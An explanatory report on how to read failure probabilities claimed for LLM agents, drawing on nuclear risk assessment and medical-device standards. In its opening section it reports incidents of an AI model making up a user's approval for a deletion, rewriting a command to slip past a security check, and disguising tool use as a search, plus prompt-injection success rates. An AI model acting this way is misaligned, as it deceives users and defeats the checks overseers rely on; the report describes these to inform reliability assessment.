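# How to interpret numerical failure probabilities claimed for AI agents

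## What a failure probability states and what it assumes

A failure probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a system is to fail over a stated amount of use. Engineers have long used such numbers for reactor protection systems and aircraft electronics, and AI vendors and laboratories now publish them for LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment system. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emails contracts to an outside supplier for an employee and accidentally shares confidential files with the supplier. Such a leak can result from a mistake or from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material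 the agent reads.

Suppose a vendor claims that its agent violates policy in at most 1 in 10,000 tasks. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent and bears the consequences of its failures, runs 200,000 tasks a month. An agent at the claimed limit would commit an average of 200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 violations a month, or 240 a year. If violations occur independently, about 19 months in 20 will have between 12 and 29 violations, and the deployer has a roughly even chance of at least one on any given day.

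### The five parts of a claim

Whether 20 violations a month is tolerable depends on details that the vendor's sentence leaves out. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. Anyone who uses that definition has to say what counts as a failure, how to measure use, and what mix of inputs, users, tools and environments the system meets in real use. Reliability engineers call this mix the operational profile. A claim about an agent also needs to state the evidence behind it and the exact system version, since vendors change their products often.

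Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a figure of the same size as the vendor's, reporting that this language model circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is one output of the model, and an agent may need many to finish a task.

| Part of the claim | The vendor's claim | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Event counted as failure | "Violates policy", with no policy named | Circumventing a restriction to reach a goal the user had set |
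| Unit of exposure | Task | Completion |
| Operating conditions | Missing | Anthropic's internal traffic, including test transcripts |
| System version | Missing | Final snapshot, plus some incidents from a near-final one |
| Evidence | Missing | Automated monitoring of recorded traffic |

The event that a failure probability refers to needs a more careful definition than it usually gets. In one incident Anthropic describes, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user approved it. In another, it rewrote a command so that a malfunctioning security check would not recognise it, and a separate safeguard then blocked the command. A deployer who counts blocked attempts as failures will get a higher number than one who counts only the violations that got through.

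Operating conditions can change a failure probability just as much. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, imagine a knife developed by machine learning that fails on some apples and on most things outside the kitchen. Its failure probability would differ between a European household and a commercial kitchen, so a figure is meaningless without a specified setting. The setting also includes the tools an agent uses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with it. For one behaviour, using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of that error to differences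 between the replay environment and the real one. Their data also exclude enterprise customers, API use and conversations with attached files, for which many deployers would want a figure.

A product name can cover more than one language model. In a prompt-injection test on coding tasks, Anthropic found that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. But a safety filter had rerouted about 95% of the answered requests to an older language model, Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the rerouted requests and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 itself answered. Changing the filter would therefore change the product's failure rate, even if both language models stayed the same.

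A complete version of the vendor's claim might read: "Release 4.2 of the agent, with its current tools and instructions, makes a payment outside the written refund policy in at most 1 in 10,000 customer-service tasks, given the deployer's usual mix of tasks. This is based on 30,000 such tasks, in which reviewers found no payments outside the policy."

### Converting between units

Williams and colleagues count turns, and Anthropic counts completions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra compares two language models over more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks. Converting between these units requires arithmetic and usually an assumption.

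A vendor's claimed failure probability of "1 in 10,000" may apply to each step rather than each task. If an agent takes 50 steps per task and steps fail independently, the probability that a task contains no violation is 0.9999^50, or about 0.995, so about 0.5% of tasks contain one. For a deployer running 200,000 tasks a month, that is about 1,000 tasks with violations, compared with 20 if the figure were per task. To meet 1 in 10,000 per task, the agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 500,000 per step.

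Independence between steps is doubtful, though. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) points out that each step in an agent's trace (the recorded sequence of its steps, tool calls and results) depends on the context before it. However the steps depend on each other, the share of bad tasks cannot exceed the sum of the step probabilities, 50 × 0.01% = 0.5%. The share is lowest, at 0.01%, when the bad steps all fall in the same few tasks and every step in those tasks is bad. The per-step claim is therefore compatible with anything from 20 to 1,000 bad tasks a month.

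The same conversion works for operating time and fleet size. If a task takes six minutes, a rate of 1 violation in 10,000 tasks is one violation per 1,000 hours of operation. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) cites a required rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for some flight-critical avionics. The agent's rate is a million times higher, though a policy violation is a very different event from the loss of a flight control function. If fifty deployers of this size use the agent, they will see a total of 12,000 violations a year.

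### Chance, belief and confidence

Bishop and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the world (aleatory) from uncertainty in people's beliefs about the world (epistemic). Probability applies to software failures because nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure or when those inputs will turn up. This answers an objection some software experts once raised, that chance plays no part because programs fail systematically, always in the same circumstances. LLM agents add another source of chance because they usually generate text by random sampling, so the same request can succeed nine times and fail on the tenth.

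The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen occasion of use, which for an agent is usually one task. It can be read as a long-run frequency, the share that would fail if the deployer could run an unlimited number of tasks from its usual mix. For a fixed agent in fixed conditions, this rate has one definite value, which nobody knows exactly. An assessor who is 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 is expressing a degree of belief about that value. More testing can reduce the doubt about the rate, but even a deployer who knew it was exactly 1 in 10,000 could not predict which tasks would fail.

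A failure probability is a separate number from the confidence placed in it, and people often give only the probability. When Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s, the original requirement for its software-based protection system was a probability of failure on demand no worse than 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this figure was strong enough. A review of the wider plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted that. According to Bishop and colleagues, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be.

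### The zero-failure bound

The simplest evidence for a low failure probability is a run of tests in which nothing failed. Let p be the true probability of failure per task. One task passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would take a great deal of luck. To claim with confidence C that the true value is below p, the tester makes the run long enough that an agent failing at rate p would have a chance of only 1 − C of getting through it:

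(1 − p)^n = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the tester needs about 3/p clean tasks for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Solving the formula for p instead gives the zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure probability still compatible, at a stated confidence, with a run of n clean tasks.

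Bishop and colleagues use the textbook case of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a claim of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. (The formula gives 4,603. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every value of p as equally plausible needs one fewer.) Supporting the vendor's claim at 95% confidence takes 29,956 failure-free tasks. It takes about 46,000 at 99% confidence and about 9,200 at 60%. A single failure during the test raises the 95% requirement to about 47,400 tasks.

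Showing that a failure rate is below a bound takes far fewer samples than estimating the rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate takes about 10 million samples. The same relative precision at 1 in 10,000 takes a million. Testing the claim that an agent fails at most 1 in 10,000 times takes 30,000 tasks without a failure, but an agent whose true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing. An agent with a tenth of that failure rate passes about 74% of the time.

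All these figures assume that the trials are independent. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) submitted nine chemical substances ten times each to three agents that read hazard statements from a regulator's pages. This produced 267 usable results, but they put the effective sample size between 9 and 267 because repeated runs on one substance are not fresh trials. Treating every run as independent, they estimated the best agent's failure probability at 0.05% to 3.6%. Counting by substance raised the upper end to 33.5%. Similarly, a vendor who reaches 30,000 runs by repeating 3,000 different tasks ten times each may have evidence for only 1 in 1,000 if repeated runs of a task always end alike. That would allow 200 violations a month. Outcomes also depend on each other when an agent carries memory or tool results from one task to the next, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou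 and colleagues restrict their method to tasks run in fresh sessions.

The test inputs must also be representative, with each kind of task appearing in the same proportion as in real use. This matters all the more because failures cluster. Kim and colleagues found that, on one template for arithmetic word problems, about 82% of a small OpenAI language model's failures involved a single value, the fraction 2/7. If the vendor's test omits a type of request that makes up 1% of the deployer's tasks and fails 5% of the time, that type adds 100 violations a month, which no number of clean tests on the other 99% would reveal. Nessler and colleagues want testers to draw fresh random samples from a precisely defined domain of use. They reject fixed test sets for certification because information about a fixed set can leak into training.

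Finally, the bound assumes that the judge deciding whether a task failed never misses a failure. For agents, the judge is often another language model. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking and describe their measurement procedures as validated but possibly imperfect. If the miss rate is known, the correction is simple. A judge that catches half of all violations doubles the bound, so 30,000 apparently clean tasks support a bound of 1 in 5,000, and the deployer should allow for 40 violations a month. Measuring the miss rate requires a separate check of the judge against cases whose true outcome is known.

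### Model-relative probabilities

These assumptions make up a risk model, the mathematical description used to calculate a failure probability. In the risk model behind the zero-failure bound, the tests are n tosses of a biased coin, each read correctly. The 95% confidence accounts for chance variation in the tosses, but not for the possibility that the tests did not behave like coin tosses. A probability of this kind is model-relative, meaning it holds only if the risk model behind it is right. Bishop and colleagues accept that doubt about the assumptions should lower an assessor's confidence, and that the size of the reduction will probably depend on expert judgement. Once someone has quantified the doubt, they can use probability theory to include it in the claim.

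The gap can be large. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes running a language model several times on each small action and taking the consensus. Its basic error model assumes that runs err independently, so two runs both err with probability p². If p is 1%, both err in 1 case in 10,000, which is the vendor's figure. If the same difficult inputs cause both runs to err, the probability stays at 1 in 100, and the deployer gets 2,000 violations a month instead of 20. The paper justifies the assumption on the grounds that the runs use different random seeds and sampling settings, and it also analyses a relaxed version. Kim and colleagues' results count against the basic version, at least for arithmetic, where majority voting over repeated runs filtered out the random errors but left the systematic ones.

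People measure some failure probabilities for agents by running tasks or monitoring traffic and counting failures. They compute others from a risk model of the agent's parts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, for example, test a tool such as a redaction filter N times, count k failures, and take an upper confidence limit that extends the zero-failure bound to cases where k is above zero. From such limits they calculate the worst-case probability that a sequence of tool calls violates policy. Their calculation does not require the tools to fail independently, but it assumes that an attacker cannot influence how often they fail.

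The third way is to ask experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with misuse and includes questions such as how often attackers would succeed at a given step of a cyberattack with help from a language model of stated ability. The estimator gives a probability, a minimum, a maximum and a confidence in that range. This method can cover events that no one could safely test. But the answer is a degree of belief and isn't based on a count of failures, so its usefulness depends on how well the estimator's earlier probabilities have matched what happened.

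## Nuclear power: adding up accident sequences

A deployer running 200,000 tasks a month can check a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by counting failures over 30,000 tasks, which takes less than five days. Nuclear engineers can't measure the rate of severe accidents by running reactors until they melt down, so they calculate it from the failure rates of pumps, valves, generators and operators, which fail often enough to count. This calculation is called probabilistic risk assessment.

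### From initiating event to core damage

Analysts begin with a list of initiating events, which are upsets that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. For each one they draw an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch wherever a safety function has to work. A path through the tree is an accident sequence.

The probability at each branch usually comes from a fault tree, which starts from the failure of a system and works back to the component faults that could cause it. At an OR gate any one fault is enough, and at an AND gate all of them must occur together. The fault probabilities come from operating records (failures per demand or per hour of running), with estimates of human error where an operator has to act.

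An invented plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, and either one can run the safety equipment. Each generator has a 0.005 chance of failing to start, a 0.012 chance of stopping too early and a 0.003 chance of being out for repair. Any one of these faults disables the generator (an OR gate), so their probabilities add up to a failure probability of about 0.02. (The exact figure is 0.0199. Zhu (2004), in *Criteria for Assessing the Quality of Nuclear Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, notes that simple addition is fairly accurate in most cases.) The plant loses emergency power only if both generators fail (an AND gate), which has a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 if the failures are independent. It then relies on a pump driven by the reactor's own steam, and this pump has a 5% chance of failing before power comes back.

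| Accident sequence | Calculation | Frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power lost, a diesel works, electric cooling pumps fail | 0.03 × 1 × 0.00001 | 0.3 |
| Grid power lost, both diesels fail, steam-driven pump fails | 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Small pipe break, emergency water injection fails | 0.002 × 0.0005 | 1.0 |
| Core damage frequency | Sum | 1.9 |

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The sum is the core damage frequency, here about one accident in 530,000 reactor-years. A real assessment has far more sequences, and a full one also estimates how much radioactive material escapes and whom it harms. A second common measure, the large early release frequency, counts only accidents in which a large release happens before people nearby can evacuate. Some researchers now build similar trees for AI misuse, using expert estimates in place of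 the component data a reactor analyst would have.

The tree shows an operator which equipment matters most, which is useful even if the total is wrong. But the total covers only the sequences somebody thought to include. It is also very sensitive to the AND gates, where multiplying small probabilities produces tiny ones.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

The two diesels in the example probably share a manufacturer, a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, so bad fuel could stop both. That would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several components, safeguards or copies fail together.

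The simplest way to include it is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its twin. If each component fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = [(1 − β)p]² + βp

With p = 0.02 and β = 0.05, the independent part is 0.00036 and the shared part is 0.001. The total is 0.00136, over three times the figure obtained by assuming independence. The frequency of the sequence in which both diesels fail rises from 0.6 to 2.0 per million reactor-years, which raises the plant's core damage frequency from 1.9 to 3.3 per million reactor-years.

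If the shared causes disable all three diesels, adding the third lowers the probability of losing them all only from 0.00136 to 0.00101, because no number of identical generators can bring it below βp. If the diesels failed independently, the third would cut that probability by a factor of 50. In *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) cite risk models of real plants in which the loss of both grid and emergency power contributes up to 70% or more of core damage frequency.

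Zhu examined what happens when analysts leave out common-cause failures, using a proposal to let a reactor's cooling-water pumps stay out of service for up to 100 hours instead of 25. Standard importance measures ranked two events in which a pair of pumps failed together fairly low. But without those two events, the calculation greatly underestimated how much the longer outages would raise core damage frequency, which was what the regulator was asking.

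The same formula applies to the repeated runs in *The Six Sigma Agent*. If two runs each err 1% of the time and β is 0.1, the deployer can expect about 216 violations a month, compared with 20 if the runs erred independently. Analysts can estimate β for diesel generators from decades of maintenance records, but they can't use those records to estimate it for two copies of one language model, which may share far more than a tenth of their errors.

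### The American benchmarks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals in 1986 on the principle that nuclear power should not add significantly to the other risks people face. It set the limit at 0.1% of those risks. An average American's yearly chance of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit for prompt death from a reactor accident was 1 in 2 million a year. The same calculation for cancer deaths gives a limit of 1 in 500,000 a year.

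For the light-water reactors that make up the American fleet, the NRC uses core damage and large early release as stand-ins for deaths, because calculating deaths requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) explains how the NRC derived the health objectives and these substitutes. The table's limits on increases come from *RG 1.174*, the NRC's guide to judging proposed changes at a plant.

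| | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large early release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark for the whole plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Increase the NRC regards as very small | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million |
| Increase it will consider if the plant's total is below the benchmark | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| Increase it will not normally accept | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million |

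The benchmark for core damage has the same digits as the agent vendor's claim, but the benchmark is per reactor-year and the claim is per task. A reactor at the benchmark would suffer core damage once in 10,000 years on average. At the claimed rate, the deployer's agent, which handles 2.4 million tasks a year, would commit an average of 240 violations a year. To average only one violation in 10,000 years, it would have to fail in no more than 1 task in 24 billion. Preventing refunds outside policy does not require a standard nearly that strict.

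The NRC also requires more than an acceptable risk figure before it approves a change. Its *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) distinguishes "risk-based" decisions, which rest solely on the calculated figure, from the "risk-informed" decisions the agency makes. A proposed change must comply with existing regulations or get an exemption, keep several layers of defence, preserve safety margins, cause no more than a small increase in calculated risk, and come with a plan for monitoring.

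### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The first large result for risk assessment was Part 53, a new, voluntary licensing route for reactors that the NRC began developing before the order and approved in March 2026. In *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates describes probabilistic risk assessment as central to Part 53, whereas its role under the older rules is largely complementary.

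Part 53 sets no fixed limit on core damage. Applicants must use "comprehensive risk metrics" and meet performance objectives acceptable to the NRC, according to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. They can propose their own. The NRC (2026) explained in its response to public comments that core damage may have no useful definition for some designs, such as molten salt reactors. The 1986 health objectives remain one acceptable choice.

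Some commenters wanted a specific number. Others pointed out that the existing measures took years of research and negotiation, and doubted that an applicant could develop a new one and get it approved within a single application. The NRC replied that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough", and in August it published a *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026) on acceptable ways to develop the metrics. Developers of LLM agents face a harder version of this problem because they have no agreed counterpart to core damage as a starting point.

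A further proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, followed in July 2026. Its draft guidance sorts initiating events by frequency:

- Events expected at least once in 10,000 reactor-years get the traditional conservative analysis.
- Events between that and once in a million reactor-years get a realistic analysis, with an evaluation of the main uncertainties.
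- Rarer events generally need no analysis, unless another regulation requires it.

For the first two groups, the analyst must use the upper 95% confidence bound on the event's frequency. An event with a best estimate of 1 in 20,000 but an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 therefore gets the stricter treatment. This sensibly counts uncertainty against the applicant, but only the uncertainty that the analyst has quantified.

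The proposal would also let operators use risk calculations when deciding whether they can change a plant without asking the NRC first. The calculated increase would have to stay below 1 in 2 million per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 20 million for a large early release, with the plant's totals below the usual benchmarks. The NRC's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the package overall in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), but warned that its breadth and speed could produce contradictions. The committee also questioned a statement in the draft guidance that complying with the older rules inherently provides enough layers of defence. Those rules grew out of experience with large water-cooled reactors, and there is little experience with new designs.

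NRC staff presented the agency's *Executive Order 14300* (2026) at a public meeting in August. They expected to publish the final rule in December 2026 and were still asking whether the change to plant modifications would work for facilities that use digital systems.

### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

The NRC's main guidance on uncertainty in these calculations is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), also known as NUREG-1855. It divides lack of knowledge into three types, a division that Bensi and colleagues trace to work by Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s.

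**Parameter uncertainty** is uncertainty about the numbers that go into the trees. Very large earthquakes, for example, are too rare for anyone to know their frequency precisely. Analysts give each input a probability distribution and carry these distributions through the calculation to get a distribution for core damage frequency. For many decisions, including those under Regulatory Guide 1.174, they compare the mean of that distribution with the guideline.

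When two components' failure probabilities are estimated from the same data, multiplying their means understates the mean probability that both fail. Suppose the failure probability of the plant's type of diesel is equally likely to be 0.005 or 0.035. The average is 0.02, as before. Both diesels are of this type, so either both have the low value or both have the high one. The chance that both fail is the average of 0.005² and 0.035², which is 0.000625, or 56% more than 0.02². The difference arises even if the diesels never fail from a shared cause. Drouin and colleagues call this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation and explain when analysts have to include it.

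**Model uncertainty** arises when experts disagree about how to represent something and no approach is clearly more correct. MELCOR and MAAP, two computer codes that simulate a melting core, make different assumptions about how debris moves and blocks the flow. Both fit the available data well, but the data are too limited to show which assumptions are better. Drouin and colleagues also give digital control systems as an example, because engineers don't fully understand how they fail.

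Analysts usually pick one approach, then rerun the calculation with credible alternatives to see whether the decision would change. In the invented plant, raising β from 0.05 to 0.2 increases core damage frequency from 3.3 to 7.7 per million reactor-years, still far below the benchmark of 100 per million, so a dispute about β would not matter for that comparison. It could matter for a proposed change, where the limits are much tighter. If a plausible alternative pushes the result over a guideline, the operator can refine the analysis, narrow the request, add safeguards or commit to monitoring. Analysts can also weight each approach by how credible they find it and use the average in the result. Drouin and colleagues say this is not typical, though a major NRC study from 1990 and some earthquake assessments have done it.

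**Completeness uncertainty** comes from what the risk model leaves out. If analysts know of a gap, such as accidents during shutdown, they can extend the assessment or do a separate, deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing part is small. They can't do either for a cause nobody has thought of. The NRC's course gives the example of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where boric acid badly corroded the reactor vessel's lid. In some such cases, engineers had assumed the wrong conditions around a leak and greatly underestimated the corrosion rate.

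The NRC relies on safety margins, monitoring and defence in depth to guard against unknown causes. The eCFR defines defence in depth as independent layers of protection arranged so that the plant never depends exclusively on one layer, however robust.

The NRC has procedures for all three types of uncertainty, but the reported frequency normally includes only parameter uncertainty. The vendor's zero-failure bound also leaves out what the NRC would call model uncertainty, such as a judge that misses violations, and completeness uncertainty, such as a type of request missing from the tests.

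### Predictions and accidents

The first full assessment was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed for the US government. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Its widely read summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites.

After criticism in Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were "greatly understated". It blamed thin data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty. But it thought the method was sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly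 melted after a valve stuck and operators made mistakes. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so its trees had been a better guide than its estimate of the total risk.

By the time of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is one per 2,900 reactor-years. Since a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, it is fairer to count three accidents, or one per 4,800 reactor-years. (Including smaller fuel melts, such as those at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would raise the rate.)

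If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, we would expect 1.45 accidents over that period, and the chance of three or more would be about 18%. The record looks worse than the benchmark but is still consistent with it. A rate of 1 in 100,000 for the whole historical fleet is much harder to believe, because the chance of three or more accidents would then be about 1 in 2,000.

In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected data on 174 nuclear accidents since 1946. They estimated that accidents costing at least $20 million now happen at a rate of 0.002 to 0.003 per plant per year, or about one a year worldwide. Most of these involve no core damage, so the rate can't be compared directly with a core damage frequency. Fukushima alone accounted for 60% of the total cost, and they calculated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years. That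 forecast depends heavily on the statistical curve they fitted, because there have been so few very large accidents.

The industry responds that past accidents do not reflect the risk at present plants. Chernobyl's design had no full containment building and could become more reactive as its cooling water boiled away. Operators elsewhere changed their training after Three Mile Island and added backup pumps and generators after Fukushima. In Wheatley and colleagues' data, the accident rate fell significantly after Chernobyl, which supports part of the industry's argument.

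*Disowning Fukushima* (2014), by the sociologist John Downer, examines how experts defended risk assessment after the Fukushima accident. Some argued that the assessments had not failed, or that Japan's failure had no bearing on assessments elsewhere. Others said that people had broken the rules, or that engineers had since fixed the flaws. Any of these may be true in a particular case. But if experts can always find such a reason, no accident will count as evidence against the calculations.

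If improvements make the old record irrelevant, as the industry argues, then that record can't support the new number either. Showing a core damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 reactor-years without an accident, which is almost 700 years for the 440 or so reactors now operating. An agent vendor who replaces the language model every few months also loses the old record, but can build a new one within days.

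### Sizewell B and the limits on software claims

Software is hard to fit into a fault tree because it doesn't wear out at a steady rate the way a pump does. British regulators faced this problem at Sizewell B, where they accepted a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 for the protection software after experts failed to agree on 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues explain why the higher figure was acceptable.

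The software was the primary of two protection systems. The secondary one used simpler hardware and covered fewer functions, but either could shut the reactor down in the situations they both covered. When reviewers went back over the safety case for the whole plant, they found that they could make a stronger claim for the hardware, which was partly why 1 in 1,000 was enough for the software. As an invented example, suppose both systems may fail on at most 1 in 10 million demands, and that they fail independently. Software at 1 in 10,000 then needs hardware at 1 in 1,000, but if the hardware can achieve 1 in 10,000, the software needs only 1 in 1,000.

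The regulators accepted the revised figure of 1 in 1,000 on qualitative evidence, mainly the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code without running it. Statistical testing came only after the reactor had its licence. It supported the revised figure with high confidence but did not prove the original, stronger claim.

Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time was that assessors who were reasonably confident of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as certain. This tenfold margin ignores the remaining chance that the software is much worse than either figure. Bishop and colleagues later worked out when such a step is justified, using what amounts to a doubt-adjusted bound, a failure probability that includes the chance that the main claim is wrong.

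After Sizewell B, a British government study group recommended that regulators formally recognise how much confidence an assessment deserves. Its members discussed a rule that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable", to match the existing British rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody had adopted it by 2011, although the nuclear regulator's 2006 principles required independent teams to check the finished software and assess the test programme.

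Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still discourages claims of very low failure probabilities. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* generally limit claims about common-cause failure to 1 in 100,000 demands, even for simple systems, and call for weaker claims where a system is complex or new. In *Licensing of Safety Critical Software for Nuclear Reactors*, ONR and several other national regulators advise "extreme caution" towards any claimed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a single software-based system.

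The agent vendor's claim is right at that threshold. Reactor protection software has a narrow job and code that engineers can inspect line by line, yet experts still could not agree on a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 for it. An LLM agent takes open-ended requests, and inspecting its code reveals little about what it will do. However, the agent vendor has the advantage of being able to run large numbers of representative tasks cheaply.

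Nuclear regulators have not set a comparable figure for AI. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American regulators acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify how often an AI component will fail. They focus on how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has, and they encourage designs that let the rest of the system tolerate a failure of the AI.

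## Medical devices: risk estimates without a software failure rate

Regulators accepted a failure probability for software at Sizewell B, although it was ten times higher than the one first required. Medical device makers usually don't give one. They estimate how often a broken part or a user's mistake will hurt someone, but their arguments about software rely mostly on how severe the harm could be and what else would prevent it.

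### Severity and two probabilities

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Between the fault and the harm comes a hazardous situation, a circumstance that exposes people to a possible source of harm. Analysts can therefore split the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

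P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), an Indian edition of the official international guidance, gives the example of a 220-volt wire inside a device. The insulation cracks (probability 0.01) and falls off (0.1), then somebody switches the device on (0.1) and removes the cover (0.1). Multiplying these gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000. P2 is 0.1 for discomfort, 0.01 for a burn and 0.001 for death, so the probability of death is 1 in 100 million. The multiplication assumes that the events are independent, which is questionable if people remove the cover because the damaged wire has made the device malfunction.

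The same method works for an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient at a controlled rate. Suppose a worn part makes the pump run too fast in 1 of 10,000 infusions. The alarm fails to sound in 1 of 100 such cases, and the nurse misses half of the silent ones. These invented figures give

P1 = 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

or one undetected overdose in 2 million infusions. If 1 in 100 of these overdoses is fatal, the probability of death is 1 in 200 million infusions. A group of hospitals that gives a million infusions a year would expect an undetected overdose every two years and a death every 200 years.

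The maker then compares each risk with its own criteria, often on a chart of severity against probability. The guidance gives five example bands for the probability of harm:

| Band | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| Probable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Occasional | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Improbable | Below 1 in 1 million |

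A maker can apply such bands per use, per device, per hour or across a population, so the labels mean little without the unit. Suppose 1 in 20 of the agent's policy violations harms a customer. If the agent violates policy at the vendor's claimed limit, the probability of harm is 1 in 200,000 per task. That counts as "remote", but at the deployer's task volume the agent would harm a customer about once a month.

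Unlike the US nuclear regulator, ISO 14971 sets no numerical benchmark for acceptable risk. Each maker writes its own policy, taking account of regulations, the state of the art and the concerns of those affected. Van Vroonhoven, who led the working group behind the standard, explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* that makers also have to judge all the remaining risks together, because several small ones can add up to a large one. Van Vroonhoven describes the split into P1 and P2 as helpful but optional. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), a discussion on a forum for regulatory specialists, O'Leary argues that the split is useful for teaching but that nobody should use it in practice.

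If a maker can estimate only one of the two probabilities, the guidance suggests setting the other to 1. For the pump, that would mean treating every undetected overdose as fatal. The probability of death would rise to 1 in 2 million, which is still "improbable", so the maker might not need a better estimate of P2.

### Why software failure gets a probability of 1

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for medical software. Its guidance on applying ISO 14971 to software, *Medical device software* (2009), states that software does not wear out and that all its failures are systematic. For example, a database that makes no provision for running out of space may overwrite old records whenever it is full, but never before then. The IEC concludes that nobody can accurately estimate the probability of such failures, so makers usually have to judge the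 risk by severity alone.

Bishop and colleagues point out that even systematic failures can have a probability. The stronger objection to estimating it is practical, because measuring these failures takes extensive data and experts have not agreed on an estimation method, according to the guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. The guidance recommends a qualitative judgement over a number with high uncertainty.

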